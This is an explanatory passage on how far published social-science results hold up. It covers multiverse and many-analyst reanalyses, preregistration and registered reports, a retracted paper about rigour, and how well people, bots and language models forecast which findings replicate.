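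The data files used 99 to mark a missing test score, as the accompanying notes explained. An applicant who left the 99s in would conclude that the programme raised scores by about 0.15 standard deviations in one state and lowered them by about 0.16 in the other. Without the 99s, the programme had almost no effect in either state. Ferman and Finamor randomly chose which state each applicant would analyse first.

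Among applicants who knew how to run the analysis, 7.8% of those who would first get the expected positive result spotted the error straight away, compared with 8.8% of those who would first get the surprising negative one. This was the planned comparison, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). Ferman and Finamor later realised that answers for the second state were informative too. Combining the answers for both states gave a difference of 1.4 percentage points (p = 0.05), on which they base their statement that people are almost 20% more likely to spot errors with unexpected results. They disclose that they had not planned this analysis, but they still chose this specification after seeing the data.

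The experiment is more convincing as evidence that people miss many errors. Over 90% of both groups overlooked this one at first. Even if the 1.4-point difference is real, about 922 of every 1,000 errors that produce an expected result would go unnoticed, compared with 908 that produce an unexpected one. That difference would hardly bias a whole literature. Researchers who spend months on a dataset probably catch more errors than job applicants do, but they may also have stronger reasons to stop checking once the result suits them.

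### Eight ways to analyse the walking study

A result whose numbers reproduce and whose code is sound may still not be robust. A multiverse analysis tests this by running every combination of the choices that an analyst considers reasonable. In the walking study, suppose there are three such choices: whether to keep the 16 people who skipped their walks, whether to test memory at once or a day later, and whether to adjust for age. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications:

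| Walkers who skipped | Memory test | Adjusted for age | Difference in words | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | A day later | Yes | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Kept | A day later | No | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Kept | At once | Yes | 0.7 | 0.27 |
| Kept | At once | No | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Dropped | A day later | Yes | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Dropped | A day later | No | 1.1 | 0.12 |
| Dropped | At once | Yes | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| Dropped | At once | No | 1.6 | 0.025 |

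A specification curve plots such estimates from smallest to largest, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one. Here the published estimate of 1.6 words is the largest, and the median is 0.9. All eight estimates favour walking, but only two are significant.

The curve also shows how much each choice matters. Dropping the 16 walkers adds 0.7 words on average, testing memory immediately adds 0.5, and not adjusting for age adds 0.2. A reader deciding whether to believe the result should therefore think hardest about the decision to drop the walkers.

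The eight p-values are not independent evidence, because they all come from the same people. In their 2020 paper *Specification Curve Analysis*, Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson test all the specifications together. For an experiment like this one, an analyst would randomly reshuffle which people count as walkers, rerun all eight specifications, and repeat this many times. The shuffled groups differ only by chance, so the analyst can count how often chance alone gives a median of 0.9 or more.

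### Many analysts with one dataset

A multiverse contains only the options that one team thought of. In a many-analyst study, independent researchers each analyse the same data as they think best. Several early projects found that their answers could differ widely:

- Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) had 29 teams test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a significant relationship, and nine did not.
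- Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans. No two teams processed them in the same way, and they disagreed about several of the nine hypotheses.
- Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration weakens public support for social policies. The estimates ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive.
- Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test hypotheses about financial markets. The estimates varied between teams by about as much as the teams' own standard errors would suggest for sampling error.

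The organisers of such projects may have picked questions that experts were likely to disagree about. To find out what is typical, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 studies drawn from the SCORE sample. At least five researchers reanalysed each claim, and 457 people completed 504 reanalyses. The reanalysts could read the original paper but had to plan their own analysis.

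Each reanalyst did two tasks. In the first, they could run as many analyses as they liked but had to reach a single conclusion about the claim. In the second, they had to produce one estimate to compare with a specific number in the paper. They sometimes received instructions for the second task, such as whom to exclude, but they still chose the statistical model.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| New estimates within 0.05 of the original d | 34% |
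| New estimates within 0.20 of the original d | 57% |
| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Claims that every reanalyst supported | 34% |
| Claims that more than half of the reanalysts supported | 80% |

The disagreements were concentrated in certain claims. If every reanalysis had the same independent 74% chance of supporting the original claim, all five reanalysts would agree with the original for only 22% of claims, not the 34% observed. Some claims must therefore depend much more on the choice of analysis than others.

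A margin of 0.05 is strict. In a study the size of the walking trial, the standard error of d is about 0.18, so an estimate could fall outside the margin and still differ from the original by much less than sampling error. But all the analysts of a claim used the same sample, so sampling error can't explain why their estimates differ. A reader should allow for more uncertainty than the paper's confidence interval shows, because the interval is calculated as if the chosen analysis was the right one.

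The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median d of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original papers. Aczel and colleagues say the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both.

Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning anyone to a treatment. Nearly half of the experimental claims had the support of every reanalyst, compared with less than a third of the observational ones. Random assignment reduces the need to choose control variables. Results were about equally robust in large and small samples, and reanalysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly disagreed with the original no less often than others did.

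These results probably make published research look somewhat better than it is. The project needed data, which most authors had not shared, and it excluded papers whose results had failed to reproduce. Five reanalysts also can't try every reasonable approach. But some of the differences may come from mistakes by the reanalysts, who received $100 per study. Other researchers judged whether the methods were acceptable but did not check the code.

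### Changing one choice at a time

The Institute for Replication's project on economics and political science had seemingly more encouraging results. It reanalysed 110 papers published in 2022 and 2023 in 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Teams reproduced more than 85% of the published results. They also changed parts of the original analysis and reran it. In these reruns, 72% of the originally significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and the median new effect was 99% as large as the published one.

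Some changes did much more damage than others:

| What the team changed | Estimates that stayed significant | Reanalyses |
|---|---|---|
| Control variables | 78% | 973 |
| How to measure the supposed cause | 78% | 160 |
| Statistical method | 76% | 348 |
| Whom or what to include in the sample | 64% | 966 |
| How to measure the outcome | 45% | 96 |

Only three of the papers that had reported significant results lost all of them when reanalysed. But 96% of papers lost significance for at least one test, so some claims in a paper may be weaker than its main one.

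The project also asked six separate teams of analysts what predicted robustness. Results were no more robust when their authors had more academic experience, worked at more prestigious institutions or had shared their raw data. The clearest pattern was that reanalysis teams with more coding experience found less robustness, perhaps because they knew where to look for problems. The 72% might therefore have been lower if experienced coders had checked every paper.

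Teams mostly chose their papers from a short list. This could have distorted the results if they had picked papers they thought were weak, but only 3.6% said they had chosen a paper because they doubted its main results.

### Why the two projects seem to disagree

Conclusions held up about equally often in the two projects. Reanalysts supported the original claim 74% of the time in one, and significant estimates stayed significant 72% of the time in the other. The projects seem to contrast because they report effect sizes differently, and "34% within 0.05" sounds much worse than "99% of the original".

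The first figure describes how far individual estimates moved, while the second is only the median, which could still be 99% if half of the new effects were much larger than the originals and half much smaller. In the economics and political science papers, 9% of the new effects were at most half the original size, 16% were at least double, and 6% changed direction. The other 69% were between half and twice the original size, a far wider range than a change of 0.05 of a standard deviation usually allows.

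How closely a reanalysis matches the original also depends on where it starts. A team that changes one setting in the original code keeps all the other choices, so its estimate will correlate strongly with the original. An analyst who makes a new plan may change several choices at once, which can weaken the correlation. Suppose two specifications estimate the same effect in a study the size of the walking trial. Their estimates will fall within 0.05 of each other over 60% of the time if they correlate at 0.95, but only about a third of the time if they correlate at 0.8.

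Changing one choice at a time can also understate how far the original result was from the alternatives. In the walking study, the three specifications that differ from the published one in a single choice give 1.4, 1.1 and 0.9 words, an average of 1.1, while all seven alternatives average 0.8.

The journals' rules probably account for some of the difference too. Authors who know that an editor or a stranger will run their code have a reason to check it first. Miske and colleagues exactly reproduced 65% to 72% of the papers they tested from journals that required data sharing, compared with 40% from journals that didn't. But the papers from journals with these requirements also came mostly from economics and political science, so the rules may not be the cause. Half of the 62 journals required data sharing by mid-2025, up from about a quarter in 2018.

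A reader can reasonably use the 72% for a recent paper from a leading economics journal, while the 74% is a better guide for a single main claim from another field. Neither figure is a robustness rate for all of social science, and both apply only to papers whose data others can get.

### Poor specifications and different questions

Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad argue in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021) that a multiverse should contain only specifications that are equally good ways of answering the question. Including worse ones can make a solid result look fragile.

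Suppose that walking improves memory by making people fitter, and an analyst adds the option of adjusting for fitness at the end of the month. The multiverse would grow from 8 specifications to 16, and the adjustment would remove part of the effect that the study was meant to measure. If the adjustment halved every estimate, the median across all 16 would be about 0.6 words instead of 0.9, even though the evidence for the effect had not changed.

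The objection can also count against the original result. Of the eight specifications above, the four that keep everyone are better, because dropping the people who skipped their walks spoils the random assignment. None of those four is significant, so a careful reader would trust the result less than if they knew only that two of the eight were significant.

Analysts should give a reason for every option they include and leave out those that are clearly worse. For some choices, though, nobody knows which option is better. Poor methods don't seem to explain the disagreement in the study by Aczel and colleagues. Reanalyses that other researchers rated high in quality agreed with the original papers no more often than those rated medium. But the raters judged only whether an approach was acceptable, so they could have approved two methods that were not equally good.

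Analysts may also disagree because they are answering different questions. Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl raised this objection to the red-card study in 2021. Whether darker-skinned players get more red cards could mean whether they receive more in total, or whether a referee would treat a darker-skinned and a lighter-skinned player differently for the same foul. These questions call for different control variables, so two analysts who give different answers may both be correct.

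Aczel and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by rejecting ambiguous claims and letting reanalysts read the original paper. But they worded the claims in general rather than statistical terms, and they could not test how much ambiguity remained. Reanalysts did not agree more closely when samples were large, which suggests that the remaining ambiguity was considerable. Larger samples should bring estimates closer together only if all the analysts are estimating the same quantity.

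This changes what a fragile result means, but fragility is still a problem because abstracts and news reports usually state claims broadly, such as "walking improves memory". If the claim holds for words recalled immediately but not for words recalled a day later, both analyses may be right, but the broad claim is too strong.

### What a fragile result says about its authors

A fragile result doesn't prove that the researchers searched for it, because they may have planned a single analysis that happened to produce it. Two of the eight specifications in the walking study give a significant result, so a team that chose one at random would have a 25% chance of getting a significant result, while a team that tried all eight and reported the best would be certain to get one.

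The likelihood ratio for search is therefore 100 / 25 = 4. If 20% of teams search in this way, a significant result from such a fragile set raises the probability of search from 20% to 50%. If six of the eight specifications had been significant, the probability would rise only to 25%. The 50% may be too high, because honest teams don't choose specifications at random. If everyone in the field tests memory immediately, that choice is hardly suspicious, even if it gives the larger effect.

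A robust result doesn't rule out selective reporting either, because reanalysts can only work with the data they receive. If the walking team had left its attention and mood scores out of the shared file, reanalysts could not have included them in a multiverse analysis.

Patterns across many papers are better evidence of selection. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* found that published results clustered just past the threshold for significance, but reanalyses of the same data did not. About 14% of results went from significant to non-significant on reanalysis, and only 3% went the other way. If the original researchers had made their choices without regard to significance, and the reanalysts had no preference for either outcome, the two percentages should have been much closer.

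As with any pile-up of p-values, we can't tell from the imbalance whether authors or journals selected the results. Some reanalysts may also have looked for ways to make results disappear, although the Institute told them this was not the aim. The cause matters less for deciding whether to believe a claim than for judging its authors. A result that appears in only one or two of several equally good analyses is weak evidence, even if the authors planned those analyses in advance.

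## Do preregistration, registered reports and open data make results more trustworthy?

Reanalysing a finished study can show that its result depends on one choice, but not whether the researchers made that choice before or after they saw the data. Preregistration can show this if the plan is detailed and somebody reads it. A registered report also stops a journal from rejecting a study because of its results. The evidence for registered reports is stronger than the evidence for preregistration alone, and registering a study without a detailed plan seems to achieve little.

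### What each safeguard blocks

Suppose that before recruiting anyone, the walking team publicly registers a plan to compare all 144 people on the words they recall immediately, without adjusting for age. If the team later drops the 16 people who skipped their walks, anyone who reads the plan can see the change. Preregistration therefore limits specification search. It does much less to reduce publication bias, because the team can still choose not to publish a disappointing result, and a journal can still reject it.

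A registered report deals with both problems. The team sends a journal its hypothesis and methods before collecting data. Reviewers can ask for changes while there is still time to make them. The journal then agrees to publish the study whatever the results, provided the team follows the plan.

*The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* (Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2020) was a registered report on whether researchers trust preregistered work more. Its results were inconclusive, and many journals would probably have rejected it, but *Royal Society Open Science* published it because the journal had already accepted the plan.

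Open data block neither search nor publication bias. They let other people look for problems, and authors who expect that may take more care.

### Positive results in registered reports

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports.

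Researchers choose which format to use, so the format may not explain the whole gap. They may prefer a registered report for a hypothesis they doubt, since they will get a publication even if the hypothesis fails. Many of the 71 registered reports were also replications, sometimes of findings that people already distrusted. But even among those that were not replications, only half had positive results.

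The 96% is suspicious whatever one thinks of registered reports. If π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, then

share of tests with a positive result = power × π + α × (1 − π)

With π at 0.5, power at 0.8 and α at 0.05, this gives 42.5%, close to the rate in registered reports. Without selection, ordinary articles could reach 96% only if nearly every hypothesis were true and the studies had at least 96% power. Many negative results must therefore be left out of these articles or turned into positive ones.

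It is harder to say how far the 44% reflects less bias and how far it reflects riskier hypotheses. A positive result in a registered report should still count for more. With the same inputs, 94% of positive results are true if the false-positive rate is 5%, but only 73% are true if specification search has raised it to 30%.

### Registration with and without a plan

A preregistration normally includes an analysis plan in psychology, but often doesn't in economics. Researchers who register a trial with the American Economic Association must give a few basic facts about it and can choose whether to attach a plan. Because of this, *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) could separate the effect of registering a trial from the effect of writing an analysis plan.

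They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They counted a trial as preregistered if it had been registered before it ended. This is a loose definition, and only 29 of the 83 preregistered trials had been registered before they started.

Registration alone made no visible difference. Results from preregistered trials were about as likely as others to fall just past the 0.05 threshold rather than just short of it. The difference was 2 percentage points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). With a detailed plan, the share just past the threshold was about 10 points lower than in preregistered trials without one. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one:

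| Trials | Articles | Significant results more likely to be published by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 231 | 1.67 |
| Preregistered | 83 | 1.65 |
| Preregistered, no plan | 39 | 2.09 |
| Preregistered, with a plan | 44 | 1.38 |

This seems to favor plans, but trials with a plan did not have significantly fewer results just past the threshold than trials that were not preregistered. If writing a plan prevents p-hacking, they should have. Perhaps plans looked effective in the first comparison because the trials registered without one were unusually weak. Some researchers may have registered those trials only because a journal required it, as the Association's journals have done for field experiments since 2018.

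Brodeur and colleagues accept that authors' own choices could explain these patterns. They also warn that the link might disappear if journals made plans compulsory, because reluctant authors could write plans with little content. Their comparison of trials with and without plans was not in their own plan, and they call it exploratory. Randomised trials in economics show little p-hacking, so plans may matter more for other methods.

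In 2019, Thomas Schäfer and Marcus Schwarz found that 64% of preregistered psychology studies had positive results, compared with 79% of others. The median effect was also smaller, with a correlation of 0.16 compared with 0.36. The preregistered group included registered reports, but their average effect of 0.18 was similar to the 0.22 for ordinary preregistered studies. The smaller effects could mean that preregistration reduces exaggeration, or that researchers who preregister tend to study subtler effects.

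### Departures from the plan

Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans. Of 27 preregistered studies that *Psychological Science* published between 2015 and 2017, only two fully followed the plan. Researchers disclosed all their departures in just one of the other 25 studies, and disclosed none in nine.

In the economics trials, about a third of the estimates in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention. Eight articles reported none of their registered outcomes. Many registered outcomes never appeared in the published article, and economists have no firm custom of telling readers about such changes. Vague wording makes departures hard to spot, because a team that registers "health outcomes" instead of "incidence of cardiac arrest" can report almost any health measure and still appear to follow its registration.

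Departing from the plan isn't necessarily bad. If half the participants drop out, or the planned model turns out to be unsuitable, following the plan may give a worse answer. Rubin (2025) argues that a plan that allows departures gives readers no more information about how severely a study tested its claim than no plan would. If the team felt free to depart from its plan, readers don't know what it would have done with different data.

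That is true of the changed analysis. But if the researchers also report the planned analysis, readers can rely on that and treat the changed one as a suggestion. The argument fully applies only when the researchers leave out the planned result.

Reviewers rarely catch undisclosed departures from a preregistered plan, because few journals ask them to compare the article with the plan. Clearer Thinking's *Is Tackling “Importance Hacking” the Next Frontier in Improving Psychology Research?* surveyed psychologists, and 74% said that an unacknowledged departure in the main analysis would be grounds for rejecting a paper. *Psychological Science* made the comparison part of its editorial process at the start of 2025.

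### Data that nobody checks

Shared data and code make it much easier to reproduce a paper's numbers, but in the Institute for Replication's project on economics and political science, sharing raw data was not associated with more robust results.

Someone also has to examine the data. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) describes a well-known paper on deadlines that *Psychological Science* published in 2002. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026) reports that another researcher had received the data privately in 2006. Uri and colleagues, who run the blog Data Colada, examined the files only after a replication appeared in July 2026, and concluded that somebody had tampered with the data. The journal retracted the paper within days of their first post. If the files had been public, someone might have noticed sooner, though another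 researcher had already had the data for twenty years.

Critics who find a problem may struggle to publicise it. According to Replication Index, a blog that often criticises psychological research, journals have few places for a reanalysis that contradicts a published paper. A correction on a blog will reach far fewer readers than the original article.

### A retracted paper about rigour

In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*, after six years of work by four laboratories. Each laboratory proposed four new findings from its own pilot studies and tested them again with large samples and preregistered plans. All four laboratories then replicated each finding. The replications gave a significant result in the expected direction 86% of the time. When a different laboratory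 ran the replication, the effect was on average 97% as large as in the first laboratory's confirmatory test.

The authors included some of the best-known reformers in psychology, such as Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, who co-wrote "False-Positive Psychology". They credited the high rate to large samples, preregistration and openness. The Center for Open Science's *The reforms are working* presented the paper as evidence that such reforms can improve replicability.

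The paper stated that the authors had preregistered all their analyses. Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024), in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, reported that the analysis behind the paper's title had not been preregistered. The original plan was to study a "decline effect", the idea that merely investigating a phenomenon might make it shrink. The project found no support for this, and the paper put most of those results in the supplement. Jessica Hullman (2023), in *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, searched the project's files and found analysis plans from 2018 and 2019, but neither described the main analysis of replicability.

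The critics also objected that the project had no comparison group of studies done without these practices, so it couldn't show that the practices had raised the replication rate. Its measure of success was generous too. It included laboratories' replications of their own findings, and it counted a replication as successful if the result was significant in the predicted direction, even if it didn't agree with the confirmatory test. Spiegeloog's *Shall we do it Again?* (2024) gives a success rate of 71% on the measure the critics preferred.

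The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. Its notice cited the false statement about preregistration, misstated hypotheses, incomplete reporting, and outcomes and analyses chosen with knowledge of the data.

Hill (2024), in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*, quotes the authors' reply, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors." They said they would correct the inaccuracies, consider the other criticisms and submit a new manuscript, which the journal had invited. Hullman (2024), a reviewer in the investigation, rejects the suggestion in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that the problem was a mistaken sentence about preregistration. The retracted paper also said that the laboratories had to preregister their pilot studies, but she found only a handful of those registrations, and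 an early draft had called the registrations optional. Earlier reviewers had asked for more information about the pilots.

Andrew Gelman, the statistician who published her account on his blog, noted that many papers with similar faults remain in print. That seems fair, but whether the work was preregistered matters more for a paper that recommends preregistration than for most others.

The retraction doesn't mean that the 16 findings were false. The 97% isn't very surprising either, because nobody had selected the confirmatory tests for significance, whereas older projects started from published effects that journals had selected that way. The project is reasonable evidence that effects shrink little when nobody selects the first result for significance, but we can't tell from it which of the practices helped or how reliable the findings would have been without them.

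### Checking a preregistration

The word "preregistered" got past the reviewers and editors of a leading journal, but a reader can check the essentials in a few minutes:

1. Open the link. If there isn't one, or it leads to a folder without a plan, treat the study as unregistered.
2. Compare the registry's date with the dates of data collection in the paper. A plan written after the authors had seen the data offers no protection.
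3. Look for the paper's main claim in the plan. The outcome, the groups compared, the rules for excluding people and the statistical test should all match.
4. Look for planned outcomes that the paper doesn't report.
5. See whether the authors list their departures and give the planned result as well.

In the walking study, a plan that said only "we will test whether walking improves cognition" would fail at the third step because it leaves open whether to test memory, attention or mood, and whom to exclude. For a registered report, the reader can compare the paper with the protocol the journal accepted. If the main analysis isn't in the plan, the result may still be true, but the reader should treat it as exploratory and wait for a test on new data.

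### Valid and important results

A claim can pass every one of these checks and still be wrong. In *Credibility Beyond Replicability*, Vazire, Schiavone and Bottesini argue that psychologists should work on four kinds of validity, of which replicability concerns only a part. The walking study could fail on any of them:

| Kind of validity | Question | Possible fault in the walking study |
|---|---|---|
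| Statistical conclusion | Do the data support a real difference? | The team tried eight analyses and reported the best |
| Internal | Did the treatment cause the difference? | The walkers took the test in the morning, the others in the afternoon |
| Construct | Did the study measure what it claims to? | Recalling 30 words may say little about memory in daily life |
| External | Does the result apply elsewhere? | Office workers may differ from retired people |

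Preregistration mainly helps with the first. A team can plan a confounded comparison or a poor measure in great detail.

The Implicit Association Test is a disputed example of a poor measure. It times how quickly people sort words and pictures, and many researchers have used it to measure unconscious attitudes. Replication Index's *Open Science Requires Open Admission of Mistakes* (2026) argues that nobody ever validated the test to the standard needed for assessing individuals, and that its scores mostly reflect attitudes people already know they have, mixed with a lot of measurement error. Its defenders disagree, and preregistering another study that uses the test wouldn't settle what the scores mean.

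A result can also be real but much less interesting than the paper makes it sound. Clearer Thinking, whose Transparent Replications project repeats studies from recent papers in leading psychology journals, calls this "importance hacking". The term covers exaggerated claims, hype and effects too small to matter. Even if the walking team's result replicated, the team would be importance hacking if it wrote in its abstract that "walking protects the ageing brain", because it measured only how many words office workers recalled after a month.

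In the project's first 12 replications, ten results held up. Clearer Thinking found no substantial p-hacking in any of the 12, but it found many descriptions that overstated what the results meant. The team often noticed this only after rebuilding the study from scratch. The project guesses that 40% of such papers were p-hacked 15 years ago. At that rate, the chance of finding no cases in 12 papers would be well under 1%. But at a rate of 20%, it would still be about 7%, and a specification search may leave no trace in a single paper.

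The project then asked psychologists to divide recent papers in the top five journals into four groups. On average, they thought 41% were real contributions, a little over a quarter were real findings published only because of importance hacking, about a quarter would not replicate, and almost 6% were fraudulent. They also rated importance hacking a more severe problem than p-hacking.

These are opinions, and probably not typical ones. The project emailed more than 2,500 psychologists and also advertised the survey, but only 210 people answered any of the main questions and about 100 answered this one. They had also just read a definition of importance hacking written by people who consider it a serious problem. Earlier in the survey, respondents estimated that 55% of papers would replicate, but their answers to this question imply 68%.

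Still, readers can look for importance hacking without data or special training. They can compare the claim in the title with what the participants did, and look up the size of the effect in its original units. In the walking study, the effect was 1.6 more words out of 30.

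## Can people or machines tell in advance which results will replicate?

People can predict which results will replicate somewhat better than chance. Groups of researchers have usually been right about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. Automated systems have only recently shown some skill on claims whose replication results were still unpublished. Neither has clearly done better than a forecast based only on the original study's p-value.

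Replications are slow and expensive, so a good forecast of their results would be valuable. SCORE, the programme that tested 274 claims, began as an attempt to produce such forecasts by machine. According to Zimmer (2026) in *The New York Times*, the DARPA manager who thought of it wanted a kind of credit score for studies.

### How forecasters work

The simplest method is a survey. Participants estimate the chance that each claim will replicate, and the organisers average their answers.

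In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if a claim replicates and nothing if it fails. Someone who thinks the claim has a 70% chance of replicating expects a contract to pay 70 cents on average, so they have reason to buy at 55 cents. Buyers push the price up, and people who doubt the claim push it down by selling. If trading ends at 62 cents, the market's forecast is a 62% chance of replication.

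SCORE used a form of structured group discussion in which each participant first reads the paper and privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate of the chance of replication. Participants then see and discuss everyone's estimates and reasons before privately estimating again. The organisers use a formula to combine the second estimates. *repliCATS-SCORE*, the dataset from this work, covers 4,000 claims and 38 such formulas.

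Statistical models trained on past replications identify which features of a paper are associated with successful replication. Researchers can also use language models to predict replication, either from the paper's text or by simulating the study's participants.

One of the three main ways researchers score forecasts is classification accuracy, the share of claims for which the forecast was on the right side of 50%. It can be misleading, because if 66% of the claims replicate, a forecaster who predicts success every time will score 66%.

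The AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that did not replicate. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

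### Forecasts by people

Even people who aren't researchers have some ability to predict which results will replicate. Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology about 27 prominent findings. Those who read only a short description were right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for those who were also told how strong the original evidence was.

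Researchers do a little better when they pool their judgements. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) cites combined data from earlier projects in which markets were right 73% of the time and surveys 66%. Markets overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points and surveys by 12.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest exercise, which was part of SCORE. It produced forecasts for 3,000 papers, but there were only 37 replications to check them against. One team used markets and surveys, another used group discussion, and both had a median AUC of 0.76. Median accuracy was 73% for the markets team and 68% for the discussion team, a difference of about two claims out of 37. With so few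 claims, the margin of error around 73% is about 14 points.

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher success rates, 76% for markets and 78% for discussion, based on what it calls the "best performing metric". Each team's scores ranged from 68% to 76% for markets and from 59% to 78% for discussion. Picking the best of several scores after seeing the outcomes inflates the result, as a specification search does, so the medians are a better guide.

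Chandrashekar and colleagues ran prediction markets and surveys on 28 classic findings in social psychology and decision making, which students at the University of Hong Kong were replicating. Market prices implied an average 70% chance of replication, but 16 findings (57%) replicated. The market and the survey were each right about 18 findings (64%), only two more than if they had predicted that every finding would replicate.

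Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43 overall, but at only 0.08 in the first round of 12 studies and 0.56 in the second round of 16. With so few studies in each round, chance could easily produce a difference that large. Chandrashekar and colleagues had not preregistered their analysis and recommend reading their results together with those of other projects.

### Beginners and experienced forecasters

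Experience in judging research doesn't clearly help people predict which results will replicate. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2025) compared 88 undergraduates with 98 more experienced people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers. Participants of both kinds worked in small groups to discuss claims from preprints. The experienced participants scored much higher on a quiz about statistics and research methods (11.9 out of 22, versus 6.6).

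The team could check the forecasts for 29 claims, of which 19 replicated. After discussion, beginners were right 69% of the time and experienced participants 61%. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time. The beginners may have done better simply because they were more optimistic and most of the claims replicated. They forecast an average replication rate of 69%, compared with 65% for the experienced group. When the team combined each group's estimates, accuracy was almost the same, at 66% for beginners and 64% for experienced participants. Quiz scores were unrelated to accuracy.

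None of the participants specialised in all the topics, which ranged from humour during Italy's lockdown to deaths among older Mexicans. But specialists have done badly too. Marcoci and colleagues describe a survey in which experts predicted the results of replications of five mouse studies of cancer. None of the replications succeeded. The experts had published about 90 papers on average, yet they correctly predicted whether a replication would be significant only 30% of the time.

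### Forecasts by machines

Some early models seemed promising, including the one that scored 14,000 psychology papers, but SCORE's results were worse. In *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) tested three AI systems built to predict what human experts would say about a claim. The systems came somewhat close to the overall spread of human forecasts but could not tell claims that replicated from claims that failed.

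One of SCORE's approaches was a market of trading programs, or bots. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained bots on 402 past replications and had them trade on 30 new claims in 2023. All the closing prices were between 0.61 and 0.76, so the bots predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, and 17 did.

In a second version, researchers traded alongside the bots. Prices varied more, from 0.35 to 0.90, but were on the right side of 50% for only 16 claims. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that these mixed markets usually matched or outperformed the bots. The mixed markets did have a smaller average error in four of six fields. However, the published prices give Brier scores of 0.249 for the bots and 0.246 for the mixed markets, hardly better than the 0.25 from predicting 50% every time.

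The best recent test is the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), a public competition with three rounds. Teams could use any automated method, including language models. They received the outcomes of hundreds of past replications to learn from. For each new claim, they then received its wording, details of the article and, when available, the effect size and p-value.

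| Round | Claims | Share that replicated | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | Replication rate of top-rated fifth minus bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

The teams failed in the first round but improved greatly after the Center gave them its outcomes to learn from. In the third round, 61% of the top-rated claims replicated, compared with 29% of the bottom-rated ones. These figures somewhat overstate how well the teams could predict replication, because they use each team's best set of forecasts, which nobody could identify until the outcomes were known.

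The first two rounds used claims from SCORE, while the third used claims from a project on health behaviour. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams expected too many successes in the third round because they had learned from rounds with a higher replication rate. The models may also have learned patterns peculiar to SCORE. But the third round had only 41 claims, with about eight in the top fifth, so the weaker results could partly be bad luck. Before the third round, the Center for Open Science had said that automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a practical way of evaluating research.

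*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint about the first two rounds, gives the median team's AUC as 0.53 and then 0.66. It considers the top models in the second round at least as good as earlier efforts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison. The median team also did better in that round than someone predicting success every time, which most of the other forecasters did not do by much, if at all:

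| Forecasts | Correct | Correct if predicting success every time |
|---|---|---|
| Market or survey, 28 classic findings | 64% | 57% |
| Beginners, 29 COVID-19 claims | 69% | 66% |
| Experienced participants, same claims | 61% | 66% |
| Bots alone, 30 claims | 57% | 57% |
| Bots and researchers, same claims | 53% | 57% |
| Median team, first round of the Challenge | 51% | 52% |
| Median team, second round | 63% | 55% |

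### Models that already know the answer

A language model may appear to predict whether a study will replicate when it has already read the replication's result. This problem, called leakage, affects any test that uses published replications. For example, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had four models play the participants in 14 studies that others had already tried to replicate. If the simulated answers supported the original finding, the team counted that as a prediction that the study would replicate.

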